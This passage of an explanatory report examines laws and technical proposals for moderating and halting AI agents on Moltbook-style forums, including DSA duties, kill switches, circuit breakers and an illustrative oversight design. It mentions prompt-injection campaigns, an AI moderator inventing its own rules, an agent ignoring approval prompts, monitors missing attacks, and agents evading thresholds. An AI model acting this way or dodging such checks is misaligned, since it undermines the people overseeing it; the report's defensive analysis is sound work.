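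Article 14 would have required Schlicht to learn enough about his AI moderator to explain it, though not to hire a human one. He would have struggled to write that explanation in January, when he said he had no idea what the program was doing. A moderator that made up its own rules as it went along would also have been hard to defend as objective.

If an operator hides or removes a post, or suspends an account, because of illegal content or a breach of its rules, Article 17 requires the operator to give the affected user its reasons. These must include the facts behind the decision, the rule or law in question, any use of automated means, and the ways to challenge the decision. To comply, Moltbook would need to record why it took each decision.

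The duty has two exceptions that matter on an agent forum:

- The operator owes no explanation if it has no electronic contact details for the user, as with Moltbook's unclaimed agents.
- The operator need not explain the removal of deceptive commercial content posted in bulk. This would cover many spam campaigns, and probably some of the token-minting posts in m/general.

Article 20 contains the DSA's clearest requirement for human involvement. An online platform must let users complain about moderation decisions free of charge for at least six months. Qualified staff must supervise the decisions on these complaints, and the platform can't rely on automated means alone. Clawd Clawderberg could therefore sort the complaints and suggest answers, but it couldn't decide them alone. A person who approved hundreds of its suggestions an hour without reading the posts probably wouldn't be supervising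 the decisions.

If Moltbook's moderator made 2,000 wrongful removals a day, one in ten led to a complaint and each complaint took five minutes to review, staff would need about 17 hours a day, or slightly more than two full-time people. Complaints about correct decisions would add to that, but reviewing complaints would still take far fewer people than reading every post.

Nothing in these articles requires a person to read posts before or after publication. Article 8 forbids EU countries from imposing a general duty on platforms to monitor what users post. An operator can lose its protection from liability if it knows about illegal content and doesn't act quickly. This gives it a reason to deal with reports, but it can use software to do so.

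Article 23 of the DSA also requires platforms to suspend any "recipient of the service" who frequently posts obviously illegal content, after a warning. If the recipient is the agents' owner, a suspension could cover all of that owner's agents and stop a spammer from continuing with another one. Moltbook would first have to know that the agents belonged to the same person.

### The exemption for small firms

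Article 19 exempts small firms from many of the duties on online platforms, including the complaint system in Article 20 and the suspensions in Article 23. A firm is small if it has fewer than 50 staff and an annual turnover or balance sheet of no more than €10 million. Moltbook almost certainly qualified for the exemption before Meta bought it. A forum run by one person and an AI agent would qualify too, although it may need an outside check on its moderator more than a large company does.

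Small operators still have to publish their moderation rules, accept reports of illegal content and give reasons for removals. Article 12 also requires them to offer users a contact point that doesn't rely solely on automated tools. Even a tiny forum therefore probably needs a person an owner can reach, though that person doesn't have to be a moderator.

Meta is far too large for the small-firm exemption, and under the EU's definition a firm's size normally includes its parent company's staff and turnover. A firm that outgrows the exemption keeps it for another twelve months, so Meta might claim it for Moltbook until early 2027. But the rule is meant for firms that grow past the limits, and it is doubtful that it covers a firm bought by a large company. The argument is weaker still if Meta itself now provides the service.

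Larger platforms must also publish a yearly moderation report. Article 15 requires the report to include indicators of how accurate their automated tools are and how often they may be wrong. If Moltbook no longer counts as small, Meta should eventually have to publish the kind of figure that ClueBot NG's developers have offered for years.

### A shadow ban made in error

Suppose a woman in Germany owns an agent on Moltbook and has claimed it with her email address. The agent posts a warning about a cryptocurrency scam. Moltbook's AI moderator mistakes the warning for the scam and hides all the agent's posts from everyone else. The agent keeps posting and gets no replies.

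The agent itself can't complain, because it isn't a recipient of the service. Its owner can, and she could presumably have the agent draft the complaint for her. She has these options under the DSA:

| What she can do | Whom she contacts | Article | Available against a small operator? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask what happened | Moltbook's contact point | 12 | Yes |
| Demand the reasons for the ban | Moltbook | 17 | Yes |
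| Appeal against the ban | Moltbook's complaint system | 20 | No |
| Ask for an independent review | A certified dispute settlement body | 21 | No |
| Report a breach of the DSA | Germany's digital services coordinator | 53 | Yes |
| Claim compensation for a loss | A court | 54 | Yes |

Moltbook should have emailed her its reasons by the time the ban began. The introduction to the DSA lists shadow banning as a restriction on visibility, so Moltbook owes an explanation even if it removed nothing. In July 2024, an Amsterdam court found that X had breached Articles 12 and 17 by shadow banning Danny Mekić, a Dutch researcher, without properly explaining why or giving him an adequate way to contact the company.

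The exception for bulk commercial content could leave the agent's owner without notice when she needs it. The exception doesn't apply to her, because her agent posted a genuine warning. But the moderator has classified the post as a scam, so software that skips the explanation for scams will skip it here too.

A user who never receives a notice doesn't run out of time to appeal. According to the text of Article 20 in Prighter's *Due Diligence obligations for a transparent and safe online environment*, the six-month period for appealing begins on the day the operator informs the user. She can still appeal if she discovers the ban a year later, which she might do by looking for the post while logged out, since anyone can read the forum.

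In the appeal, she needs to point out that the post was a warning and ask for the rule it supposedly broke. If Moltbook's staff agree that the moderator was wrong, they must reverse the ban without undue delay. If they reject her complaint, they must give reasons and tell her about the dispute settlement bodies, which can review the decision cheaply or for free but can't force Moltbook to follow their opinion.

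An owner can also report Moltbook to the German coordinator, the Bundesnetzagentur, which looks at whether the platform has broken the DSA, for example by running a complaint system with no people in it. The coordinator can pass the case to its counterpart in the country where the operator is established, which for a Meta service would probably be Ireland. A report could improve the system for every owner, but it is a slow way to get one agent's posts back.

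She could also go straight to court. A court can order Moltbook to follow its contract or pay compensation, though she would have trouble proving that a hobby agent's missing replies had cost her money.

If she had never claimed the agent, Moltbook wouldn't have known where to send its reasons. She might still be able to appeal by using the API key to show that she controls the agent. However, that would prove only that she has the key, and Moltbook's keys leaked in January.

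### When a court can block a forum

The DSA lets authorities restrict access to a whole service only in extreme cases. Under Article 51, a national coordinator can ask a court to restrict access temporarily if the operator keeps breaking the law, the breach causes serious harm, and it involves a crime that threatens someone's life or safety. The restriction lasts four weeks at first, and the court can allow extensions.

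Such an order might be possible if agents on a forum were organising violence and the operator refused to act. It is unlikely for a flood of spam or even a widespread theft of passwords, since neither normally threatens anyone's life. It would also be slow, because the coordinator must usually first demand that the operator fix the problem and hear the operator's views. If the order made European internet providers block the site, agents elsewhere could still post.

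### The stop button in the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act comes closer to requiring a kill switch. *Article 14*, as published by the European Commission, requires that people who oversee a high-risk AI system be able to interrupt it "through a 'stop' button or a similar procedure" that brings it to a halt "in a safe state". They must also be able to notice malfunctions, override or reverse the system's output, and remain aware that people tend to trust automated results too much.

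The requirement for a safe state matters because an abrupt stop can itself cause harm. If an agent moving a company's files had deleted the originals before finishing the copies, cutting its power then would leave files missing. The developer would need to make the agent finish the copies or restore the originals before stopping.

The consultancy Advisori's page *Article 14 AI Act* gives 2 December 2027 as the start date for these duties, which apply only to high-risk systems. A system can be high-risk because it is a safety component of a regulated product, such as a machine or medical device, or because its purpose falls within a listed sensitive area. These areas include biometric identification, critical infrastructure, education, employment, access to essential services, policing, migration, justice and elections.

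| Use | Probably high-risk? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| A forum where agents chat | No | General discussion isn't on the list |
| An AI moderator that removes spam | No | Content moderation isn't on the list |
| A personal agent that sorts its owner's email | No | Email management isn't on the list |
| An agent that ranks a company's job applicants | Yes | Recruitment is on the list |
| An agent that decides who gets a loan | Yes | Assessing people's creditworthiness is on the list |

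The AI Act is also hard to apply to a forum because a forum is mostly ordinary website software. The agents that post there and the AI moderator are AI systems, but each needs its own assessment. For example, an agent that ranks job applicants and also posts on Moltbook would need a stop procedure because it ranks applicants.

Under Article 25 of the AI Act, a company that puts a general-purpose agent such as OpenClaw to a high-risk use can become its legal "provider", responsible for building in human oversight, even if it didn't write the software. An owner who uses an agent only for private purposes generally has no duties under the Act, so Summer Yue wouldn't have had to give her email agent a stop button.

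Keeping a person in charge probably won't exempt an AI system from Article 14. In May 2026, the European Commission published its *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) for consultation. According to the law firm Arthur Cox, the draft makes clear that whether a system is high-risk depends on its purpose and area of use, not on human involvement. An agent still needs a stop procedure even if a recruiter approves every ranking it makes.

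The AI Act also exempts systems in sensitive areas that do only minor work, such as sorting documents into folders. Another law firm, Osborne Clarke, expects this exemption to be narrower than many companies assume (*European Commission publishes draft AI Act guidelines on high-risk classification*, 2026). These readings could change, since the May guidelines were a draft. Even a final version won't bind the courts (Lewis Silkin, 2026).

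Even if Article 14 covered every agent, it would have limited value for stopping a network in an emergency. Each company could stop only its own system, so someone would have to contact a thousand companies to stop a network of agents run by that many.

Under Article 93 of the AI Act, the Commission can ask the provider of a general-purpose model to restrict, withdraw or recall it where this is necessary and appropriate. This could affect many agents at once, but it is meant for models that break the rules or pose serious risks, not for responding quickly to a short-lived problem on one forum. It also can't erase copies of an open model that people have already downloaded.

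### Platform immunity in the United States

American law mostly protects operators from claims over what others post. Under Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act of 1996, an online service may not be "treated as the publisher or speaker" of information that someone else provides. Courts have also used it to protect services that remove posts. Moltbook could therefore leave most posts up or delete them in bulk without facing many successful lawsuits. Section 230 does not require human moderators or a kill switch.

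The immunity applies less clearly when programs write the posts. Section 230 protects a service against claims over material from another "information content provider", which it defines as a person or entity at least partly responsible for creating the material. A court could treat an agent's owner as that provider. The owner of the agent MJ Rathbun could then face a defamation claim, while the site that published the agent's post would be immune.

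The operator might lose this protection if it helped to create the harmful part of a post. In a 2008 case against Roommates.com, a federal appeals court denied the site immunity for discriminatory preferences that it had required its users to state. Moltbook's instruction files tell agents when to visit and give them sample commands. These instructions seem too general to make the operator responsible for a scam, but an instruction to attack a named person could make it responsible for the attack. The protection may also not cover announcements by Moltbook's own AI moderator, because they are hard to describe as somebody else's information.

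Operators are not always free to leave material online. Section 230 doesn't block federal criminal prosecutions or copyright claims. Since May 2026, the Take It Down Act has also required platforms for user-generated content to remove intimate images published without consent, including AI-generated ones, within 48 hours of a valid request. Operators need a way to receive these requests and delete the images, but may automate much of this process.

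The owner of a wrongly shadow-banned agent would have far fewer options in the United States than an owner in Germany. She could write to Moltbook, though it might not reply, or argue that it had broken its contract, though terms of service usually give platforms a broad right to remove content. A Texas law passed in 2021 requires platforms to offer explanations and appeals, but only if they have more than 50 million monthly users in the country, and industry groups have challenged it in court.

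### Shutdown rules and standards for agents

California came close to requiring a shutdown capability in 2024. Its legislature passed SB 1047, which would have required developers of the largest models to be able to carry out a "full shutdown" of the models under their control. Companies that rented large amounts of computing power to customers would have needed a way to shut down the resources those customers used. The bill wouldn't have covered forums or copies of a model outside the developer's control.

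Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047. A narrower California law, SB 53, took effect in January 2026. It requires large developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks and to report serious safety incidents to the state, but it doesn't include SB 1047's shutdown requirement. If a developer promises a shutdown procedure in its published plan, California could hold it to that promise.

Federal work on agents includes voluntary standards. On 8 January 2026, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) asked companies and researchers for evidence in its *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents*, which creates no duties. The law firm Pillsbury expects NIST's wider programme on agent standards to cover ways to authenticate agents, limit their permissions and monitor them.

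Such standards could matter even if they are voluntary. Pillsbury notes that they may influence what customers demand from suppliers and what regulators expect. A court could also consider a recognised standard when deciding whether a company was careless. A common way to authenticate agents would make it easier for an operator like Moltbook to exclude unknown ones, provided the standard also tied each agent to an owner.

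### Singapore's advice on kill switches

Singapore gives more practical advice on stopping agents than the EU or the United States. Its Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) first published the *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) on 22 January, a few days before Moltbook opened. The framework recommends that organisations have procedures to take malfunctioning agents offline. Serious alerts may call for halting an agent until a person has assessed it, and a catastrophic failure may call for terminating it.

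Organisations should also link each agent's identity to a supervising agent, human user or department, and tell users whom to contact if the agent malfunctions. A company department is easier to find than the anonymous holder of an X account. But if agents supervise other agents, the chain helps only if it ends with a person, and the framework's general emphasis on human accountability suggests that it should.

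Singapore's framework for agentic AI is voluntary, but organisations remain legally accountable for what their agents do, according to Conventus Law's *Singapore Introduces New Model AI Governance Framework For Agentic AI*. It is for organisations that deploy agents, so it wouldn't apply to most hobbyists on Moltbook. A company that used an AI moderator in Singapore would be covered, and could use the framework's advice to log the moderator's decisions and give users someone to complain to.

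In May, IMDA's *Case Study* (2026) applied the authority's framework to OpenClaw. It advises owners to keep the kill switch and logs in a separate system that the agent can't access or change. An ordinary OpenClaw installation can reach any file its owner's user account can, so a kill switch stored among those files is a poor safeguard.

The case study also recommends enforcing human approval through software instead of relying on a prompt, which the agent may forget, as Yue's agent did. It suggests that owners test this, including during long tasks, by asking the agent to clean up a folder and checking that it shows a preview and waits for approval before deleting anything.

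Another recommendation is to save OpenClaw's logs outside their default location, a temporary folder that the computer clears on restart. Otherwise, an owner who restarts the machine to stop a runaway agent may destroy the record of what it did.

Restarting may not solve the problem either, because harmful instructions can survive in the agent's long-term memory. Singapore's Cyber Security Agency, in its *Advisory on Cybersecurity Risks of OpenClaw*, advises owners of a compromised agent to rebuild it from a known good version, and to clean up its memory and connected services where necessary. Owners can rebuild it this way only if they saved a good version before the agent was compromised.

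### China's rules on agents

China has also focused on how people install and use agents. On 22 March 2026, two cybersecurity bodies issued advice for OpenClaw's users, cloud providers and developers. According to China Daily's *China releases OpenClaw security guidance for users, developers* (2026), they advised ordinary users to install the program on a dedicated device or a virtual machine (a simulated computer isolated from the real one). From 31 March to 15 April, a national standards committee consulted on more detailed guidelines for OpenClaw-type agents.

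A broader policy followed on 8 May, when the Cyberspace Administration and two other government bodies issued their "Implementation Opinions" on agents. Geopolitechs' *China's first policy framework for AI agents* describes this as the first time China has systematically treated agents as a separate subject of regulation, rather than as another use of language models.

China's policy divides agents by risk, according to City News Service's *China Unveils First Comprehensive AI Agent Regulations*. Agents in areas such as healthcare and public safety will face mandatory standards, registration with the government and product recalls, while low-risk sectors will regulate themselves. Users are to keep the final decision and be able to see what their agents do. OpenClaw hides routine heartbeat runs from the owner, which would fit badly with that principle.

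A recall comes closest to a kill switch, since it could remove a faulty agent from many users at once. A discussion forum would more likely fall into the low-risk group, where the operator would decide whether to employ moderators or prepare a shutdown. The policy seems to leave much of the detail to later standards, so its effect will depend on how the authorities define a high-risk agent and whether a recall has to disable copies that users already run.

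## Proposals for building oversight into agent networks

The law rarely requires anyone to be able to halt an agent forum, so companies mostly decide whether to build a way to do so. Researchers and vendors have proposed several methods, from identity records for agents to computer chips that stop working without a licence. Few of these are in wide use, although many agents already have a stop button.

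### Stop buttons on existing agents

In *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, Staufer, Feng and colleagues (2026) looked for such buttons in 30 agents available by the end of 2025, chosen from 95 candidates. To be included, an agent had to handle varied tasks with little supervision and have either a large public following or a major developer. The researchers recorded 45 facts about each agent from public documents, websites and demos, then gave the companies four weeks to correct mistakes. Only four companies sent substantive comments.

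Of the 30 agents, 20 had a documented way to pause or stop them. Four had none, although they can work unsupervised: Alibaba's MobileAgent, HubSpot's Breeze, IBM's watsonx and n8n. On some business platforms, customers could only stop all their agents at once or withdraw the whole deployment.

The researchers didn't test any of the buttons, so some of the 20 may not work. Some agents may also have undocumented buttons. The sample leans towards commercial products, so it is a poor guide to the hobbyists' agents on Moltbook.

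Staufer and colleagues also found that websites often can't recognise an agent. Of the 30 agents, only seven had published stable identifiers and network addresses that a site could check, and six identified themselves much as an ordinary Chrome browser does. A site that mistakes an agent for a person can't apply its rules for agents.

### Agent IDs and ways to undo actions

In *Infrastructure for AI Agents*, Chan, Wei and colleagues (2025) propose giving agents IDs as part of a set of shared systems outside the agents themselves. They compare these systems to traffic lights and speed cameras, which make roads safer without changing how anyone learns to drive.

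An agent ID identifies one running copy of an agent and uses cryptography to prevent forgery. If the agent starts helper agents, their IDs can link back to it. A separate step, identity binding, confirms who the owner is and connects that person or company to the agent. The owner's name needn't be public, because a trusted intermediary could hold it and release it only for a good reason, such as a legal claim.

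Agent IDs are of little use until many websites ask for them and many agents carry them. Large platforms could start by requiring them, as ride-sharing apps do with drivers. The main drawback is less privacy, because someone has to collect personal data that thieves could steal. The loss of anonymity may also discourage whistleblowers.

The people who most need to be stopped may also be the best at getting around safeguards. On Moltbook, according to *When Agents Talk*, people bypassed the check for agents and ran mass spam and prompt-injection campaigns. Chan and colleagues accept that criminals could steal IDs. IDs can still make it harder for a spammer to keep coming back if the platform can cancel them and getting a new one takes time or money.

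An ID could also carry certificates about an agent's safety, though these may mislead. TRUSTe, which certified websites' privacy policies, often made no checks. One study that Chan and colleagues cite found that websites with its certificate were significantly less trustworthy than those without.

Another proposal is to give agents their own entrance to a website, which the operator could close in an emergency while leaving the site open to people. This would do little for Moltbook, where only agents are supposed to post, but it might have helped Wikimedia when OpenAI's agents sent it millions of requests. A site could attract agents to the separate entrance by offering them higher limits there.

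Chan and colleagues also propose rollbacks, which let someone undo what an agent has done. A bank might reverse a payment, or a forum might remove a message that was spreading from agent to agent. The service where the action took place has to provide the rollback and pay for staff or software to judge requests. Rollbacks are easier to adopt than IDs because a single bank or forum can introduce them for its own users.

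The strongest objection to rollbacks is that owners may supervise their agents less if someone else will undo the mistakes. Chan and colleagues suggest treating rollbacks like insurance, so that an owner pays a premium or part of the cost. That would keep owners careful, but it wouldn't help with harm that nobody can reverse, such as an injury caused by a robot.

These ideas date from January 2025, and progress has been uneven. In August 2026, *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* still described the infrastructure for detecting and remedying harmful agent behaviour as less mature.

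### Agent markets with circuit breakers

*Virtual Agent Economies* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) argues that if agents that buy and sell services act faster than people can review them, safeguards have to be in place beforehand. The researchers, mainly at Google DeepMind, propose a "sandbox economy", a group of digital markets where agents trade with each other and have only controlled links to the human economy. They want to prevent a repeat of the 2010 "flash crash", when automated trading is thought to have set off a sudden fall in share prices.

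A later paper by mostly the same researchers, *Distributional AGI Safety* (2025), describes circuit breakers for such a market:

1. Software watches for warning signs, such as a rapid rise in transactions or one group of agents using an unusual share of the computing power.
2. It first slows the agents or the part of the market involved, by raising their costs or limiting how often they can act.
3. If that isn't enough, it pauses all non-essential activity.
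4. The problem goes to analysts, and full trading resumes once they have classified it and, if necessary, contained it.

The first response is much gentler than a market-wide trading halt. It could also work on a forum, where one busy community could be slowed without slowing the others.

No single company controls how far the agent market is separated from the rest of the economy, so participants would have to agree on it. Safety checks take time and computing power, so a careful agent could lose business to a careless one. Tomašev and colleagues suggest certificates that would let safer agents charge more.

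Another proposal is a small tax on each interaction between agents, to discourage spam. At a tenth of a cent each, the roughly 131,000 comments from the four accounts behind Moltbook's comment flood would have cost about $131, which might not stop a determined spammer. At one cent each, they would have cost over $1,300, but the owner of an ordinary agent that wrote 20 comments a day would also pay $6 a month.

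The greatest weakness of a sandbox is that its agents are useful only if they can affect the world outside. Every payment or email they send could also spread a fault beyond the sandbox. A person could approve each one, but Tomašev and colleagues concede that agents might send more requests than people can check. They propose starting with narrow, well-controlled markets, which is sensible but leaves open whether a sandbox would work for general-purpose agents.

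Agents could also learn to stay just below a circuit breaker's threshold. Tomašev and colleagues would therefore keep the thresholds secret and change them. On a forum, this would make it harder for owners to tell whether a halt was fair. A reasonable compromise would be to publish what the software looks for but not the exact numbers.

### A design that responds to Moltbook

*Governance by Design* (2026), published after Meta bought Moltbook, takes a more political approach. It applies the sociologist Talcott Parsons's work on the functions a society needs its institutions to perform, and argues that agent forums may develop shared norms but have no institution that turns those norms into rules. The paper also warns that Meta's commercial interests could override the norms of the largest forum, and that smaller forums such as 4claw and Lobchan couldn't make up for it.

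Such institutions would have real power only if Meta gave up some control over its own forum, which it has little reason to do. Moltbook's agents also probably have few norms to pass on, since they rarely voted against anything or returned to their own threads. Still, the warning about Meta supports a practical rule that the company that profits from a forum shouldn't be the only one able to decide whether it stays open.

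### Kill switches on sale

Businesses can already buy a kill switch for their own agents. MuleSoft, which belongs to the software company Salesforce, sells one that cuts an agent off from its language model. The agents send their requests through a gateway called a model proxy, and each request carries a signed token that identifies the agent. MuleSoft's *Detect and Contain Rogue Agents* explains how it works:

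1. A detection program flags suspicious requests, such as a possible leak of personal data.
2. A member of staff reviews the agent's history.
3. If that person chooses to quarantine the agent, the gateway refuses its requests.
4. The system logs who made the decision and when. Staff can restore the agent's access later.

Each business can adopt this on its own, but it first has to register every agent, give each one a verifiable identity and route it through the gateway. It also has to install the kill switch separately on every model proxy. MuleSoft advertises that a quarantine blocks an agent on every proxy at once, but according to its instructions, this applies only to proxies with the kill switch installed.

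The detection program sends alerts but doesn't stop anything by itself. By default, it waits an hour before repeating an alert about the same agent and problem, so if nobody sees the first one, the agent could continue for at least an hour.

Okta, which sells identity-management software, also leaves the decision to people. An administrator has to disable the agent's record, the linked application and the server that authorises it. This stops the agent from getting new access tokens, though any it already holds may work until they expire.

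The main problem with both products is that a business can't block an agent it doesn't know about. MuleSoft cites a survey in which fewer than half of 306 security chiefs could identify every agent on their systems. To address this, it offers a scanner that searches major platforms for agents. The company has an interest in making the problem look large, but the limitation is real because an agent that reaches a model by another route bypasses the gateway.

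For the same reason, these products would do little on Moltbook, where the agents belong to thousands of unrelated owners. Moltbook can already do something similar by cancelling an agent's key.

### Chips that need a licence

A more drastic proposal would put the kill switch in the hardware. *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024), from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a US think tank, describes AI chips with a built-in security module. The module would check that the chip had up-to-date software and a valid licence. The manufacturer or a regulator would renew the licence periodically, and the chip would stop working without it.

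Only a few countries make the most advanced chips, so a fairly small group could introduce the system. CNAS estimates that leading firms would need 18 months to four years to develop it. Governments would also have to track who owned the chips and sometimes inspect them.

CNAS acknowledges that a skilled attacker with physical access to a chip might disable the module. It suggests starting with chips that visibly show if someone has tampered with them, and relying on inspections until the hardware is more secure.

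Even a tamper-proof chip would be poorly suited to shutting down a forum. One data-centre chip may serve many customers, and the module could not identify which requests came from a harmful agent. The shutdown could also be slow. If licences lasted 30 days and expired at different times, a chip would run for another 15 days on average after the regulator stopped renewing them. CNAS intends the licences mainly for enforcing export controls, where that delay matters less.

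*Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) returned to the idea, but as something governments might choose if the risks became serious enough. The US Congress has concentrated on finding out where chips are. *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026) cites an estimate that smugglers took more than 450,000 advanced chips to China in 2024 and 2025.

The Chip Security Act, introduced in May 2025, is meant to detect such smuggling. A House committee's version from March 2026, quoted in Rehman's *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (2026), would give the government a year to require a way of checking whether exported chips had been diverted. Regular inspections could satisfy that requirement. The chip industry's trade association called the tracking requirements "potentially infeasible", but a congressman who supports the bill says Nvidia privately told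 him it could meet them, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026).

Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* reports that by early December 2026, congressional leaders had agreed to attach the bill to the annual defence bill. Congress had not yet passed it. The bill wouldn't create the licence that CNAS proposed. CAIS Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act*, which supports the bill, quotes a passage saying that nothing in the bill requires a kill switch. The government might learn that a chip was in the wrong country but would still have no way to turn it off.

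### A forum of 100,000 agents

None of these proposals would be enough for a forum like Moltbook, but an operator could combine parts of them. Suppose a company is planning a forum for 100,000 active agents, somewhat fewer than the 148,000 that *MoltNet* tracked in Moltbook's first month. The numbers in the following design are illustrative, and the company would have to adjust them after a trial.

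**Registration.** Three things are fixed when an agent joins:

- **The owner.** The owner confirms an email address and a payment card, and leaves a refundable deposit of $10 per agent. A separate company holds the owner's name. Each owner may have up to five agents.
- **The signature.** The agent signs each request with a secret code that stays on the owner's machine. The forum stores only a public code for checking the signature. ChatGPT Agent already signs its web requests in this way, according to Staufer and colleagues. If the forum's database leaked, as Moltbook's did, strangers wouldn't find anything there that let them post as an agent.
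- **The expiry date.** The registration lapses after 90 days unless the owner logs in and renews it. This removes agents that nobody looks after.

The deposit would put off some hobbyists. But a spammer who wanted 1,000 agents would need 200 owner accounts and would risk losing $10,000.

The server limits each agent to two posts and 20 comments a day, and all of an owner's agents combined to four posts and 40 comments. It rejects near-identical posts and anything that looks like a password or access key. It holds every post and comment for ten minutes before other agents can read it.

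These hard constraints would prevent a few accounts from flooding the forum, but not a large number of accounts. If every agent had a different owner and used its full allowance, the forum would receive 2.2 million items a day. The server therefore also has a circuit breaker. If a community receives three times its usual number of comments in an hour, the server halves all limits there for the next hour.

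Software can hide a suspicious post, but a person decides whether it stays hidden. People also decide on permanent bans, appeals and requests for higher limits. Two people must approve any change to the instruction file that agents fetch from the server.

If 100,000 agents were as active as the Moltbook accounts in the Passau data, they would produce about 167,000 posts and comments a day. The limits would prevent some of the spam, so this estimate of the work assumes that the new forum receives 150,000 a day.

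The filter has to check comments as well as posts, because Moltbook had about eight comments for every post, according to the homepage shown in *OpenClaw AI Agents as Informal Learners at Moltbook* (2026).

Suppose that 1.5% of the items are malicious, the share 10a Labs found among posts on Moltbook. That is 2,250 items a day. A filter that catches 80% of them and wrongly flags 1% of the rest would flag about 3,280 items a day, almost half of them harmless. If each flagged account has four flagged items on average and staff review them together, they have 820 cases a day.

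| Task | Cases a day | Time per case | Hours a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accounts with flagged items | 820 | 2 minutes | 27.3 |
| Appeals | 100 | 5 minutes | 8.3 |
| Requests for higher limits | 50 | 10 minutes | 8.3 |
| Random check of items the filter passed | 300 | 30 seconds | 2.5 |
| Total | | | About 46 |

If each person can review for six hours per shift, the forum needs eight shifts a day, or about eleven people working five-day weeks. At $60,000 a year each, they would cost $6.60 per agent. The company could spread the shifts over 24 hours so that someone was always on duty.

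The estimate depends heavily on the filter's accuracy. If the filter wrongly flagged 5% of harmless items instead of 1%, the total would rise to about 96 hours a day and the company would need twice as many people. A filter that missed more malicious items would reduce the workload but make the forum more dangerous.

An 80% catch rate may be optimistic for attacks designed to avoid detection. Axios reports that when Anthropic tested a monitor ten times on each of 40 simulated attacks, it missed half of the attacks all ten times. Running the same monitor again would therefore not have caught them. The random check is meant to reveal such gaps. It would find only about one missed malicious item a day, but after a month the staff would have nearly 30 to learn from.

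**Who can stop what.** One person can start a halt at any level, but nobody can keep a community or the whole site closed alone:

| What stops | Who can stop it | Time limit | Who can extend the halt |
|---|---|---|---|
| One agent | Its owner, the server or any reviewer | 24 hours, unless the owner stopped it | A reviewer who didn't order the halt |
| One community | Any reviewer on duty | One hour | A second reviewer |
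| The whole site | The shift leader | Four hours | Two of three named people, one from outside the company |

When a site-wide halt ends, the forum reopens with all limits at a tenth of their normal level. An attack might resume if nobody has fixed the cause, but it would be much smaller. Staff can return the limits to normal once they understand what went wrong.

During a site-wide halt, the server blocks new posts through every route, including direct access to the database. It also freezes the posts it is holding. The instruction file stays online with a signal to stop, and the operator emails the owners. Registrations stay valid, so most owners don't have to do anything for their agents to return.

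The ten-minute delay gives the staff a clear target of halting the site before any other agent can read the first harmful post.

**Rehearsals.** Staff should find out before an emergency whether they can meet that target. MuleSoft gives similar advice to its customers, who can practise stopping and restoring an agent that isn't doing real work. The forum could hold two kinds of drill:

- Once a month, the operator runs 100 test agents in a closed community and has them spread a harmless fake scam. The reviewers on duty don't know when it will happen. The operator records how long they take to stop the agents and whether any can still post.
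- Every three months, the operator announces a ten-minute halt of the whole site at a quiet time. Staff try every known way to post and check that the stop signal reaches the agents.

Both drills should include the restart. If all 100,000 agents tried to return in the same minute, the server would receive about 1,700 visits a second and might crash. Spreading their return over half an hour would reduce this to about 56 a second. The operator could also start with 1,000 agents and wait to see whether the trouble came back.

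The design would still leave the agents running on their owners' machines. It also assumes that the company is willing to pay for oversight and give an outsider some control.

### Risks of a kill switch

An operator with a switch that can stop 100,000 agents could use it to silence a community that criticised the company, then describe the halt as a safety measure. The time limits in the design make this harder, but a reviewer could order a new one-hour halt every hour. The rules should therefore allow each reviewer only one halt per community a day without a colleague's approval.

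A public record would also discourage abuse. MuleSoft says that its log records who stopped an agent and what else the decision affected, and that any later change to it would be visible. On a forum, the affected owners should be able to read the entry, which would help them challenge an unfair halt, though it wouldn't prevent one.

An attacker who took over the switch could close the forum and demand money to reopen it, or disable the switch before starting an attack. The proposals for chips have raised the same worry. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *Congress' Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities* argues that compulsory security features could give attackers new openings. A breach of a licence system could do much more harm than one on a forum, since a stolen signing key might let someone interfere with chips in many countries.

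The operator can reduce the danger by keeping the switch on a separate system, as Singapore's guidance on OpenClaw recommends, and by limiting it to a few fixed signals. An offline copy of the controls would let staff regain access.

Attackers may be able to trigger the switch without controlling it. Suppose a community usually receives 300 comments an hour and its limits fall by half at 900. An attacker could slow everyone with only 30 agents, each posting its daily allowance of 20 comments in the same hour. The server should therefore limit the newest accounts first and slow established members only if the flood continues.

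A halt can also do harm by interrupting agents mid-task. For example, one agent might pay another for a translation just before the site closes. The first agent's owner would lose the money and have no translation, and the second agent might be unable to deliver it or return the payment. Tomašev and colleagues point out that stopping an agent safely also requires tracking any work it has passed on to others.

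For less urgent problems, the server could use a soft stop, which would refuse new tasks but give agents a minute to finish or cancel the ones they had begun. A hard stop would cut agents off at once. Staff should keep the hard stop for cases such as theft, where another minute could do more damage than an unfinished task. They need to decide in advance which cases call for it, because there will be little time to discuss this during an attack.

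Restarting a halted agent is also risky. MuleSoft says that a restored agent returns to exactly the state it was in before the halt, but circumstances may have changed. An agent that was about to buy a train ticket might resume four hours later, when the train has left or the agent's owner has already bought another ticket. After a long halt, the server should discard unfinished requests and make agents check that each task still makes sense before they retry it.
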